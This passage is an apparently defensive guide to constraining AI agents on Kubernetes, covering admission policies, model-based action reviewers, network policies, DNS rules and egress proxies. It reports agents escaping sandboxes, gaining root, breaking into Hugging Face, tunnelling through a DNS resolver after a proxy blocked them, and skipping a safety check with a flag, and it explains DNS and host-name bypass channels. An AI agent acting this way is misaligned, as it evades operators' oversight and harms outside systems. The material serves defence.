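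His last rule needs correcting before anyone relies on it. As printed, it accepts any object without a replica count. That is harmless for a full deployment record, because Kubernetes sets a missing count to one. But a scaling request carries a smaller record, and Kubernetes can omit the count from it when the count is zero, so the rule may allow the change. For scaling requests, the condition should be `has(object.spec.replicas) && object.spec.replicas > 0`, which rejects both a missing count and a zero. An operator should also test it by sending a real request for zero replicas from a tool server's account and another from an agent's.

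Admission policies can also fail open. According to the Kubernetes documentation, when the API server cannot evaluate one of the conditions that decide whether a policy applies, it rejects the request if the policy is set to "Fail" and skips the policy if it is set to "Ignore". Podala Narasimha uses "Fail". Admission policies also cannot cover changes to admission policies themselves, which keeps administrators from locking themselves out of the cluster. RBAC therefore has to stop an agent from deleting the policy that limits it.

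### Gaps in the rules

Kubernetes has a separate API path for scaling, called the scale subresource, and a rule that covers only deployments will miss requests sent to it. Podala Narasimha's policy lists both deployments and the scale subresource. The teaching example in Kubernetes' *Explore Validating and Mutating Admission Policies* requires at least two replicas but lists only deployments, so an operator who copied it would not prevent a scale request from setting fewer than two.

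Red Hat's *CAPI / MAPI MachineSet VAPs don't cover the scale subresource* reports this gap in OpenShift, the company's version of Kubernetes. The policies that protect MachineSets, the records of how many machines a cluster should have, did not cover the scale subresource, so scaling requests bypassed them. Another component later reverses such a change, but the cluster may create or delete machines in the meantime.

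Kyverno, another Kubernetes policy engine, has a sample policy called *Restrict Scale* that covers both routes. It limits some deployments to four replicas at creation and eight when someone rescales them. But the sample is set to "Audit", so unless an operator changes that setting, Kyverno will report violations without blocking them.

A policy can also block one way of causing harm but miss another way of causing the same harm. Podala Narasimha's example covers deployments and one similar type of workload, but not Services, the records that direct traffic to pods. If RBAC lets the tool server edit Services, a bad edit could stop payments while every checkout pod keeps running. Automated analysis like AWS's finds contradictions between rules, but it would not find this missing rule, because the existing rules are consistent.

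Lists of forbidden content are especially prone to gaps. Ramhit and Khvastunov block requests that contain dangerous commands, which they listed by considering what each agent could do if compromised. They chose this approach because their tools were still changing, but for tools with a stable interface they recommend an allowlist, which rejects anything new by default. The filter for leaked credentials printed in their paper searches for three short strings, including "sk-", the start of an OpenAI key. That string also occurs in "disk-usage" and "risk-based", so the filter would block some harmless requests, and it would miss credentials in unlisted formats.

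### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve many requests tend to stop reading them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of these prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the high approval rate does not prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they pay more attention when a decision covers a whole piece of work.

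Anthropic's study of paid testers is stronger evidence. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users would.

Users also turn the prompts off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically. Many of these rules approve any Python or JavaScript program, which is nearly the same as approving everything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. OpenAI has the same problem with Codex, its coding agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of the company's own users allowed every command beginning with "python".

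One remedy is to ask for approval less often. Red Hat recommends running low-risk actions such as reading files automatically, limiting the rate of medium-risk ones such as writing files, and requiring human approval only for destructive actions and access to credentials. Podala Narasimha pairs each tool that changes the cluster with one that only proposes the change. The agent can then open a pull request, which proposes an edit to the cluster's configuration files, and a person reviews it before it takes effect. Neither source measures whether people decide better when they see fewer requests. Podala Narasimha lists approval fatigue as a remaining risk and proposes tracking approvals per incident.

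### A second model as reviewer

Anthropic and OpenAI have both replaced many human approvals with review by a second model. Unlike a written rule, this model can compare an action with the user's request, even if nobody anticipated that action.

Anthropic's reviewer receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also removes tool results, where injected text usually arrives. A fast first pass leans towards blocking, and anything it blocks goes to a slower pass that reasons about the same input. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first pass alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the two passes together 0.4%.

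The combined system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request has not agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic advises against using the system in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, which would include a production payments service.

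Some evidence from real use suggests that the reviewer does better than the average user. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The sessions were not randomly assigned, so the two groups may have involved different kinds of work.

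OpenAI's equivalent works at the edge of the sandbox. When Codex needs to do something the sandbox forbids, a separate agent approves or denies the request. OpenAI's *Auto-review* stresses that this changes who reviews a request but gives the agent no new permissions. In tests on synthetic cases, Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer denied 90.3% of actions that exceeded the user's instructions and 99.3% of injected attempts to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. Adding other categories, such as destructive deletions, lowered the second figure to 90.2%, though they considered most of the additional misses not serious enough to block. Testers also misled the reviewer into approving commands, and the authors do not expect this kind of system to provide guarantees.

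In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents had been running without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, and in August OpenAI published figures on how such safeguards might have affected the incident. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, Codex's production system prompt and harness (the program around the model) could reduce this tendency to less than 1% of its level with the plainer prompts that OpenAI uses for research models. OpenAI also ran its auto-review model on recorded runs from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

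OpenAI ran these tests itself after the event, and it gives neither the baseline rate nor the number of runs. If the baseline were 50%, a hundredfold reduction would still leave five in every thousand agents compromising outside systems. The report is also inconsistent about what OpenAI tested, because an earlier passage credits the ChatGPT harness with the reduction.

The auto-review result is encouraging because Codex stops a run after repeated denials, so the reviewer would not have to catch every dangerous action. But in normal use Codex calls the reviewer only when an action needs to leave the sandbox. The agents escaped through a package service they were allowed to contact, and OpenAI's figures do not show that those requests would have triggered a review.

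### Actions that never reach the check

Trębacz and colleagues describe a typical set of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review. The reviewer received the other 720 and denied seven. The sandbox alone has to contain the 9,280 unreviewed actions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intent could do harm inside the sandbox without sending the reviewer a request.

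A gateway has the same limit. Baroi, who works for the Kubernetes network security vendor Tigera, points out in *Multi-Layer Policy for Securing AI Agents* that once an agent holds a token, the gateway cannot control what the agent's process does with it. He proposes writing policies once in Cedar and translating some of them into rules for the node's kernel, which can refuse to open a file or a connection regardless of what credentials the process holds. But the kernel has no information about who asked for the action or whether the gateway approved it, so rules that depend on those facts have to stay at the gateway.

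If an agent takes over its own runtime, checks inside that runtime offer no protection. According to OpenAI, an agent gained root access on 9 July in the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox. A second agent did the same independently. Either could have disabled a permission check running in that machine. OpenAI's outbound network controls still stopped the second agent when it first tried to reach the internet, but it later got around them through the package service.

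An agent may not need much skill to avoid a check. In an example adapted from Anthropic's log of internal incidents, a deployment command failed a safety check, so the agent ran it again with an option that skips the check. A caller can't skip an admission policy this way, because only someone with permission to edit the policy can turn it off.

### Harm that complies with the policy

In another of Anthropic's examples, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although that job might have belonged to someone else. If the user had permission to delete both that job and their own, an ordinary gateway rule would have allowed the deletion, because the tool and arguments would have been valid even though the agent had chosen the wrong job.

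The payments agent could cause similar harm by requesting one replica. The request passes both the gateway's rule and the admission policy because one is more than zero, but a single checkout pod might fail under normal traffic. An operator could set a higher minimum for each service, but would have to update it as traffic changes. The right number may also depend on facts outside the request, such as whether a sale starts in an hour.

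Rate limits reduce the damage from such actions without anyone having to assess each one, but they are hard to set. Ramhit and Khvastunov first based theirs on how many calls each agent should normally make. These limits slowed legitimate reviews of large code changes, so they raised them to what a complete review might need. Higher limits also allow a faulty agent to do more harm.

Podala Narasimha accepts that a policy can block arguments known to be bad but cannot determine whether a permitted action is wise. An agent influenced by an attacker could write a misleading summary of an incident or propose a subtly harmful change, and only a careful reviewer would catch it. He therefore prefers to send changes through pull requests where possible. The reviewer may still miss the problem, but the configuration's history records the change, and an engineer can restore the previous version.

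## Network policy and the destinations a pod can reach

A tool gateway limits the payments agent only if the agent's pod has no other route into the cluster. By default, a Kubernetes pod can open a connection to any address, inside or outside the cluster, and accept connections from any pod. Operators restrict this with a NetworkPolicy, which lists the connections particular pods may make or receive.

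### How a NetworkPolicy closes a pod

A NetworkPolicy belongs to one namespace and selects pods there by label, a short tag such as `app: payments-agent`. According to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, a pod can make any outgoing connection (egress) until a policy that covers egress selects it. After that, it can make only the outgoing connections that at least one policy allows. Incoming connections (ingress) follow the same rule separately, so a policy can restrict one direction and leave the other open. When one pod connects to another, the sender's egress policies and the receiver's ingress policies must both allow the connection. Replies on an allowed connection are allowed automatically.

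NetworkPolicies can only allow connections, not forbid them. If several policies select the same pod, any connection that at least one of them allows is permitted. A single policy that allows all egress therefore overrides every stricter egress policy on that pod. Anyone with permission to create policies in the agent's namespace can lift the egress restrictions on the agent's pod by adding such a policy, without changing the existing ones.

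This also complicates isolating a misbehaving agent in an emergency. Podala Narasimha proposes a "kill switch" that includes applying a quarantine network policy. A standard NetworkPolicy that allows nothing would have no effect on a pod whose outbound traffic other policies already allow. The operator has to delete those policies, change the pod's labels so that those policies no longer select it, or use a network plugin that supports explicit deny rules. Even then, the plugin determines whether open connections are closed.

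The network plugin, the software that connects pods to each other, enforces network policies. On Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, EKS, the plugin runs small programs in the node's kernel. According to AWS re:Post, these programs look up the rules for each packet by its source, destination, protocol and port, then allow or drop the packet. If a cluster's plugin does not support network policies, Kubernetes still accepts them, but they have no effect.

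The first policy for the payments agent closes every pod in its namespace:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: default-deny-all
  namespace: agents
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes:
  - Ingress
  - Egress
```

The empty selector matches all pods. The policy has to list both ingress and egress as policy types because Kubernetes assumes only ingress when a policy omits the types and contains no egress rules. A default-deny policy also makes labelling mistakes safer, because an agent pod with a misspelled label ends up with no network access instead of unlimited access.

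This policy also blocks DNS, the system that translates names into addresses, so the agent can't look up the gateway. A second policy allows DNS and the gateway:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: agent-egress
  namespace: agents
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels:
      app: payments-agent
  policyTypes:
  - Egress
  egress:
  - to:
    - namespaceSelector:
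        matchLabels:
          kubernetes.io/metadata.name: kube-system
      podSelector:
        matchLabels:
          k8s-app: kube-dns
    ports:
    - protocol: UDP
      port: 53
    - protocol: TCP
      port: 53
  - to:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels:
          kubernetes.io/metadata.name: agentgateway-system
    ports:
    - protocol: TCP
      port: 8080
```

In the DNS rule, the namespace selector and the pod selector form a single entry, so a destination has to match both. A hyphen in front of `podSelector` would split them into two entries, and the agent could then reach port 53 on every pod in `kube-system`.

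The sandboxes that run the agent's scripts have their own namespace with the same default-deny policy. Suppose the package mirror runs in the cluster and a second policy in the sandbox namespace allows connections only to the mirror. If the gateway and the mirror accept connections from the pods allowed to reach them, the four policies have the following results.

| From | To | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
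| Agent | Cluster DNS, port 53 | Succeeds | The first egress rule allows it |
| Agent | Gateway, port 8080 | Succeeds | The second egress rule allows it |
| Agent | Gateway, any other port | Fails | The rule covers only port 8080 |
| Agent | API server | Fails | No rule allows it |
| Agent | Model endpoint | Fails | No rule allows it yet |
| Sandbox | Package mirror | Succeeds | The sandbox policy allows it |
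| Sandbox | Gateway | Fails | The sandbox policy covers only the mirror |
| Checkout pod | Agent | Fails | The agent's namespace allows no ingress |

If an alerting system delivers tasks by connecting to the agent, it needs an ingress rule too.

Some traffic falls outside these rules. Kubernetes always allows a pod to exchange traffic with its own node. A default-deny policy is guaranteed to block only TCP, UDP and SCTP, the protocols that carry nearly all application traffic. Whether it blocks other protocols, such as the ICMP messages that the ping command sends, depends on the plugin. A pod that starts before the plugin has processed a new policy may also run unprotected for a while. Once the plugin has processed the policy, it applies the restrictions to new pods before they start. An operator who creates a sandbox for every session should therefore install the policies well before the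 first one.

### From a name to an address

The agent still cannot reach its model. A standard NetworkPolicy can identify a destination outside the cluster only by its IP address, and the addresses of large online services change often. Allowing the provider's entire address range would also let the agent reach other customers' servers in that range. Red Hat lists this limitation as one of three gaps in running agents in ordinary containers, because agents typically call outside services such as GitHub.

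Cilium, an open-source network plugin, lets operators write rules for names instead. Engineers call these FQDN rules, after "fully qualified domain name", a complete name such as `api.github.com`. Podala Narasimha's example policy allows the agent to reach one model endpoint on Amazon's Bedrock service:

```yaml
- toFQDNs:
  - matchName: bedrock-runtime.us-west-2.amazonaws.com
  toPorts:
  - ports:
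    - port: "443"
      protocol: TCP
```

Cilium's *Layer 7 Policies* and Cilium's *Layer 3 Policies* explain how the plugin turns this name into something the node can enforce:

1. The agent's pod sends a DNS query for the endpoint's name. The node redirects the query to a DNS proxy that Cilium runs there.
2. The proxy checks the name against a separate list of permitted lookups. If the name is not on the list, the proxy refuses the query.
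3. If the name is on the list, the proxy forwards the query to the cluster's DNS server.
4. When the answer arrives, Cilium records the addresses in it. If the name matches a `toFQDNs` rule, Cilium adds those addresses to the ones the pod may contact, then passes the answer to the pod.
5. The pod opens a connection to one of the addresses, and the node checks the address and port.

Cilium generates an ordinary address rule from each name rule and keeps it up to date by watching DNS answers, so the final check uses the address, not the name.

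Permission to look up a domain name is separate from permission to connect to it. In Cilium's tutorial *Locking Down External Access with DNS-Based Policies*, a pod may look up any name but connect only to `api.github.com`. A request to that address succeeds, while a request to `support.github.com` times out after five seconds. Under a broader rule, `*.github.com`, both requests succeed, but a request to `github.com` fails because the pattern requires a subdomain.

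### Shared addresses and old answers

Name rules have all the limitations of address rules, as Cilium acknowledges. Content delivery networks, for example, serve many unrelated websites from the same addresses. If a permitted name resolves to one of these addresses, a program in the pod can connect to it and request a different site. The node allows the connection because the address and port match the rule. Catching this requires a proxy that reads the site's name in the request.

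DNS answers also expire, and Cilium then stops allowing their addresses, except those that still have an open connection. A long connection can therefore keep an address allowed after the name has moved elsewhere. By default, Cilium also keeps at most 50 addresses per name for each pod and removes the oldest unused ones first. Amazon's S3 storage service has a very large pool of addresses, and its answers can expire after five seconds, so the node may start blocking an address that a program has kept from an earlier answer. The resulting outage doesn't leak data, but repeated outages give engineers a reason to loosen the rule.

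This method depends on correct DNS answers. Cilium warns operators to intercept DNS traffic only to the cluster's own DNS server, because whoever controls a less trusted server could add addresses of their choice to those allowed under a permitted name. This could affect other pods too, since Cilium pools the DNS answers received by all the pods it manages on a node. The payments agent's policy avoids the problem by allowing DNS queries only to the cluster's server.

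### Permission to look up any name

Podala Narasimha's policy lets the agent connect to only three destinations, but its DNS rule contains the pattern `*`, which permits lookups of any name. Cilium's tutorial uses the same pattern. This is convenient because the policy never blocks a lookup, and it seems harmless because the pod still can't connect to any returned address that the policy doesn't allow.

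However, a DNS lookup can itself carry data into and out of the cluster. When the cluster's DNS server does not know a name, it forwards the query, which eventually reaches a server chosen by the domain's owner. A program can put data in the name it looks up, and the owner can put data in the answer. The pod never opens a forbidden connection, so the address rules do not block this exchange. NVIDIA's advice to limit DNS to designated servers does not close this channel if the designated server forwards queries for any name.

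An OpenAI agent used a route of this kind on 20 September 2026. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* describes the incident from OpenAI's report. The agent was in a training run, and its task required it to find information about a person. OpenAI intended it to have access only to a stored copy of the web, not the live internet. When its searches failed, the agent tried to contact a public chatbot directly, but a web proxy blocked the request. The agent then discovered that the environment's DNS resolver, the server that handles lookups, could reach the public internet. It used the resolver to send questions to an outside chatbot and received a correct answer to a test question. It then sent 18 more questions, 14 of which contained clues from its task.

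The proxy worked as intended, but it controlled only web traffic. OpenAI had based its safety case on the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring raised an alert, and OpenAI had expected the run to then stop automatically. Instead, staff had to stop it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. The agent found the gap while looking for a way to finish its task, and nobody had attacked it or planted instructions for it.

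OpenAI called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones, but it stopped the run and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It then added blocking controls at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the access. It also limited DNS queries in the environment to a short list of domains and record types (the kinds of information a query can request).

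The payments agent's policy can apply the first of those limits by replacing `*` with the names the agent needs:

```yaml
rules:
  dns:
  - matchName: "bedrock-runtime.us-west-2.amazonaws.com"
  - matchPattern: "*.*.svc.cluster.local."
```

The second line covers services inside the cluster, including the gateway. Cilium cannot apply the second limit because its DNS rules match only the name, not the query type.

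A shorter list of allowed names can also block lookups of the names on it. Pods often look up a name with the cluster's own suffixes attached before they look up the name itself, and the proxy now refuses those first attempts. Images based on Alpine, a small version of Linux, may stop at the refusal and never look up the real name. Cilium can be set to reply that the name does not exist, which lets the search continue. These failed lookups are a likely reason that sample policies use `*`, and operators who copy those policies should treat `*` as a temporary setting.

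The sandboxes don't need DNS, because they connect only to the package mirror, and a service inside a Kubernetes cluster normally keeps the same address for as long as it exists. An operator can write that address into each sandbox's hosts file, a local list that programs check before using DNS. The sandbox policy above therefore has no DNS rule. This removes the sandbox's direct route to DNS, although the mirror may still make its own lookups.

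### Name-based rules on the managed services

Most companies rent their clusters from a cloud provider, and the three largest providers offer different support for name-based rules.

| | Amazon EKS | Azure AKS | Google GKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name-based rules | Only on machines that EKS Auto Mode launches | Through a paid add-on | Through a resource called FQDNNetworkPolicy |
| Requirement | Kubernetes 1.29 or later | Azure's Cilium-based network plugin | GKE Dataplane V2, Google's newer network layer |
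| Stated limit | Unavailable on other EKS machines | Possible slowdown above 1,000 requests per second | 50 addresses per name |

AWS's *Amazon EKS introduces enhanced network security policies* (2025) announced name-based rules for EKS Auto Mode, in which AWS manages the machines and their networking. Auto Mode also lets an operator set default deny for a whole group of machines, so protection doesn't depend on someone adding a policy to each new namespace. Podala Narasimha lists name-based rules as unsupported on EKS and recommends Cilium or an egress proxy instead. His listing is correct for clusters whose operators manage their own machines.

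The same release introduced ClusterNetworkPolicy, which works on all types of EKS cluster running version 1.21.1 or later of AWS's network plugin. It lets cluster administrators set rules that namespace policies cannot override. For agents, this may be more valuable than name-based rules, because someone who controls the agent's namespace cannot bypass the administrators' rules by adding a policy that allows all traffic.

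Microsoft warns that AKS pods under name-based rules may slow down above 1,000 requests per second. A single operations agent is unlikely to reach that rate, but a package mirror serving hundreds of sandboxes might. Azure also blocks name-based policies if someone turns off the add-on's security features, so an operator should check what happens to the agent's traffic in that case.

Podala Narasimha reports that Google limits each name to 50 addresses. Cilium has the same default, but operators can raise it. A name with more addresses than the limit may work only some of the time. Podala Narasimha's GKE example also uses a standard NetworkPolicy to permit DNS. Standard policies cannot filter lookups by name, so the example leaves open the same channel as the `*` pattern, and the operator has to restrict lookups at the DNS server instead.

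### Firewalls, private endpoints and perimeters

Operators can also restrict traffic in the cloud provider's network, after it leaves the node. An attacker who takes over a node can tamper with the rules that the node enforces, but can't change the provider's firewall without cloud permissions. However, the firewall often can't distinguish pods, because its rules usually apply to machines or to subnets (sections of the network). The payments agent may therefore share a rule with every other pod on its node. To give agents their own firewall rules, operators can run them on separate nodes or, in AWS's Auto Mode, put pods on different subnets from the nodes.

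Private endpoints solve the problem of changing addresses for services that support them. A private endpoint gives a cloud service an address inside the company's own network. All three providers offer one for their model services. A standard NetworkPolicy can then allow the model by its private address:

```yaml
- to:
  - ipBlock:
      cidr: 10.40.0.12/32
  ports:
  - protocol: TCP
    port: 443
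```

The address here is an example, and `/32` limits the rule to that address. With a private endpoint for the model and a mirror inside the company's network, the agents' subnet needs no route to the internet, and unrelated websites no longer share the permitted address. DNS still needs its own restrictions, because a DNS server elsewhere in the network may still forward queries.

A private endpoint does not control whose account the agent uses. A script with an attacker's credentials could send company data to the attacker's account at the same address. A perimeter set up with Google's VPC Service Controls can include the Vertex AI model service, so Google can refuse a request that would move data out of the perimeter to such an account.

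### The metadata service and the API server

Two destinations need separate attention because the node needs to reach them but the agent does not. The first is the instance metadata service, a local address where software on a cloud machine can request information about that machine. This can include temporary credentials for the machine's cloud identity, which may have far more permissions than the agent has. The second is the Kubernetes API server, which the node contacts to find out what to run.

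The pod's own policy has to block access to both the API server and the metadata service, because the cloud firewall can't block either one just for the agent's pod. If the firewall stopped a node from reaching the API server, the node would no longer receive instructions. AWS's security groups, the firewalls it attaches to machines, don't filter traffic to the metadata service.

The default-deny policy blocks the metadata service as long as the allow rules stay narrow. A rule that allows all addresses, added for example to let a research sandbox browse the web, also allows the metadata service, which is at 169.254.169.254 on all three clouds. The rule's author can exclude that address from the range, but the exclusion has no effect if another policy allows the address.

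The API server is harder to exclude by address. Pods normally reach it through an internal service address, which the cluster rewrites to the server's actual address. Kubernetes does not define whether network plugins check the address before or after this rewriting, so an exception for one address may miss the other. In Cilium, address ranges also do not match the cluster's own nodes by default, and in some clusters the API server runs on one of those nodes.

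Cilium has a special name for the API server that covers it wherever it runs, and its deny rules override any allow rule:

```yaml
apiVersion: cilium.io/v2
kind: CiliumNetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: agent-forbidden
  namespace: agents
spec:
  endpointSelector:
    matchLabels:
      app: payments-agent
  egressDeny:
  - toEntities:
    - kube-apiserver
  - toCIDR:
    - 169.254.169.254/32
```

A cluster that uses IPv6 may need a second entry for the metadata service. On EKS, an administrator can also block the service with a cluster-wide policy, one of the uses listed in AWS News' *Enhance Amazon EKS network security posture with DNS and admin network policies* (2025).

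Podala Narasimha's design gives the agent no route to the API server, but the tool servers behind the gateway must have one. The tool servers therefore need different labels from the agent's and their own egress rules. They also need an ingress policy that allows connections only from the gateway, or another pod could call them directly.

### Pods on the host's network

All these rules depend on the pod having its own network address. A pod can instead use host networking and share the node's address and network connections. Some monitoring and networking programs need this, but an agent almost never does.

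Kubernetes does not define how NetworkPolicy should treat pods on the host's network. Most network plugins cannot distinguish these pods' traffic from the node's, so they do not apply policies to them. If the payments agent ran this way, its default-deny policy would probably have no effect, and it could contact the API server and the metadata service as the node can. According to the security company Trend Micro, a container on the host's network could also access other pods' traffic, as well as services that listen only on the node itself.

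Host networking also weakens ingress rules. Kubernetes always lets a node connect to the pods running on it, and traffic from a host-networked pod looks like traffic from its node. A host-networked pod on the agent's node can therefore connect to the agent despite the default-deny policy. Cilium has a setting that applies network policy to this traffic.

Kubernetes lets anyone who can create pods request host networking unless an administrator forbids it. Podala Narasimha forbids it with the "restricted" Pod Security Standard, a built-in set of requirements that the API server can apply to a namespace. This is particularly important for the sandboxes, because a tool server creates them at the agent's request. If the agent could influence a sandbox's settings, it could request one with host networking, which its network policies would not cover.

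### What a permitted connection can carry

A rule that lets a pod reach the model endpoint allows it to send a copy of the customer database as well as a diagnostic question. Podala Narasimha accepts the endpoint as a remaining risk, since anything in the agent's context goes to the provider. To limit the damage, he keeps credentials out of the agent's context and removes personal data from logs before the agent reads them.

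Network policies also treat every program in a pod alike. Red Hat gives the example of a pod with Node.js, which runs the agent, and curl, a tool for making web requests. If the pod can reach GitHub, both programs can, even if an injected instruction started curl. Red Hat plans to add OpenShell, an open-source sandbox that identifies the program behind each request and can apply different rules to each program. This would help when an unexpected program makes requests, but not when an agent misuses the program it is supposed to run.

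Standard NetworkPolicies do not record which connections they block. Some plugins can record them, and Auto Mode can write network events to a file. These records are worth collecting for agents because a blocked connection may be the first sign of trouble. OpenAI's agent, for example, made several failed attempts to reach the internet before it tried DNS.

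## Egress proxies and credentials the agent never holds

A network policy filters traffic by address and port, so it cannot distinguish a download from an upload. An egress proxy is a separate service that can make this distinction. It receives a workload's outbound traffic and forwards only what its rules allow. Because the proxy makes the outside connection itself, it can also add a password or key that the workload never holds.

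A cooperative proxy receives traffic only from programs that follow a setting, usually an environment variable such as `HTTPS_PROXY`. A script that ignores the setting can connect directly. A forced proxy is the workload's only route out, so the same script would get no connection.

### Moving the firewall out of the agent's pod

*Per-Pod NetworkPolicy in Practice* describes how Waldrep turned a cooperative proxy into a forced one for five agents on a working cluster. The proxy was Pipelock, his own egress firewall, which has paid features.

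Each agent originally shared its pod with a Pipelock container. Pipelock needed internet access to forward approved requests, but the agent was supposed to have none. A NetworkPolicy applies to a whole pod, so either both containers had internet access or neither did. Waldrep allowed it for both and set `HTTPS_PROXY` in the agent's container. Pipelock scanned everything the agent sent through it, but a script could bypass it.

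He then gave Pipelock its own pod, in these steps for each agent:

1. Create a Pipelock pod that may connect out on the web ports, 80 and 443.
2. Remove the Pipelock container from the agent's pod and point `HTTPS_PROXY` at the new pod.
3. Remove the agent pod's internet access, leaving only the route to Pipelock.
4. Try to get around Pipelock from inside the agent's pod.

The first agent took four hours, the fourth took less than one, and the whole job took about a day. Each extra pod uses about 50 MiB of memory. Waldrep ran all the bypass tests on the first agent but only some of them on the other four, a shortcut he says he would not take again.

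One agent used a browser that stopped working when Pipelock decrypted its traffic. Waldrep moved the browser to its own pod with direct internet access and let the agent connect to it. Pipelock still checks the web addresses the agent passes to the browser in tool calls. However, the new policy lets every program in the agent's pod connect to the browser service, so a script might call it without that check. The browser service would need its own list of permitted sites to prevent this.

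Operators can also force an agent to use a proxy inside its own pod if firewall rules drop all outbound traffic except the proxy's and the agent lacks the privileges to change those rules. A July 2026 blog post from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which oversees Kubernetes, uses firewall rules of this kind with NGINX, a widely used web server, as the proxy. NGINX also records every request in OpenTelemetry, a standard format, so an operator can match a user's message to the outside requests the agent made because of it.

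In the CNCF test, the assistant OpenClaw ran on a single-node cluster with every site blocked except nginx.org and duckduckgo.com. The post, which also promotes other NGINX products, reports no attempts to bypass the boundary. It acknowledges that the proxy does not understand an agent's intent, so limiting destinations does not make the agent's decisions correct or safe. The proxy is also another component to secure and monitor, and the post recommends using it alongside identity checks, runtime security and application-level controls.

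### What a proxy can read

Most web traffic uses TLS encryption. A proxy that only relays an encrypted connection can read the host and port that the client requests, and usually the host name in the TLS handshake. It can also measure how much data passes and when, but it cannot distinguish downloading a library from uploading a customer database.

A program can also mislead a proxy about the host name by giving a permitted site in the handshake and a different one inside the encrypted request, which works if the same servers host both. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source sandbox whose proxy partly addresses this problem. The proxy forwards an encrypted connection only if the name in the handshake matches the host the client requested, and it refuses handshakes that hide the name. But it cannot check the name inside the request without decrypting it.

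To decrypt traffic, a proxy impersonates the site by presenting the program with its own certificate for that site. The program accepts the certificate because the sandbox trusts the proxy's certificate authority (CA), which signed it. The proxy then opens a second encrypted connection to the real site. It can read and change the method (such as GET or POST), path, headers and body of each request.

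NVIDIA's OpenShell decrypts traffic by default. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, its proxy also requires the host name inside each request to match the connection's destination. This closes the gap that name-based network rules leave when several sites share an address.

### Reading from a code host without uploading to it

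Suppose the payments agent's scripts need to read the checkout service's code on GitHub but must not upload anything. A host-based rule that allows `github.com` also allows everything a caller can do there, including uploading company data to an attacker's repository.

A proxy rule can allow the HTTP method GET, which requests data, and refuse methods such as POST and PUT, which usually change something. This suits GitHub's REST API. In NVIDIA's tutorial *Write Your First Sandbox Network Policy*, a read-only setting permits GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests to `api.github.com`. When the user tries to create an issue, the connection succeeds but the proxy refuses the POST request. The log records the exact method and path.

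The same GET-only rule breaks git, because both fetching and pushing code require POST requests. To fetch, git sends a GET request for a list of branches and then a POST request to a path ending in `git-upload-pack`, so named because the server uploads the code to the client. To push, git sends a POST request to a path ending in `git-receive-pack`.

A rule by method and path can separate them. These OpenShell rules adapt the example in NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent* by leaving out the path for pushes:

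```yaml
- host: github.com
  port: 443
  protocol: rest
  enforcement: enforce
  rules:
  - allow:
      method: GET
      path: "/example-org/checkout.git/info/refs*"
  - allow:
      method: POST
      path: "/example-org/checkout.git/git-upload-pack"
```

The paths also include the repository's name, so these rules do not let a script use any other repository.

| Request | Host rule | GET-only rule | Method and path rule |
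|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch code with git | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |
| Push code with git | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Read an issue through the REST API | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if listed |
| Create an issue through the REST API | Allowed | Refused | Refused unless listed |
| Read or change data through the GraphQL API | Allowed | Refused | Cannot separate reads from changes |

GitHub's GraphQL API receives both reads and changes as POST requests to a single path, so the proxy has to read the request body to tell them apart. OpenShell can do this. NVIDIA's example allows all GraphQL reads, but the only changes it allows are creating an issue, updating an issue and adding a comment.

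By default, OpenShell logs requests that break a method or path rule but still forwards them. NVIDIA recommends starting this way to find mistakes in the rules, but the operator then has to set `enforcement` to `enforce` to block those requests.

A broad entry elsewhere in the policy may allow requests that a narrow entry blocks. NVIDIA's full example has a separate entry for Python and its package tools that lists `github.com` and `api.github.com` without any request rules. According to NVIDIA's description of the defaults, Python could send any kind of request to either host. An operator who copies the example should remove those two hosts from the Python entry, or at least test an upload from a Python script.

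### The price of decryption

Anyone who obtains the private key of a certificate authority (CA) can impersonate websites to every program that trusts that CA. NVIDIA and Cloudflare (2026) limit the damage by creating a new CA for each sandbox. Tracekit Box also restricts each CA to the hosts whose traffic the proxy has to decrypt. Pipelock will not start if every user on its system can read the key file.

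Programs in the sandbox also have to find the CA's certificate, and they look in different places. OpenShell sets six environment variables to cover Node.js, Python, curl, git and others. Cloudflare checks the usual locations on the main Linux distributions but calls this best effort.

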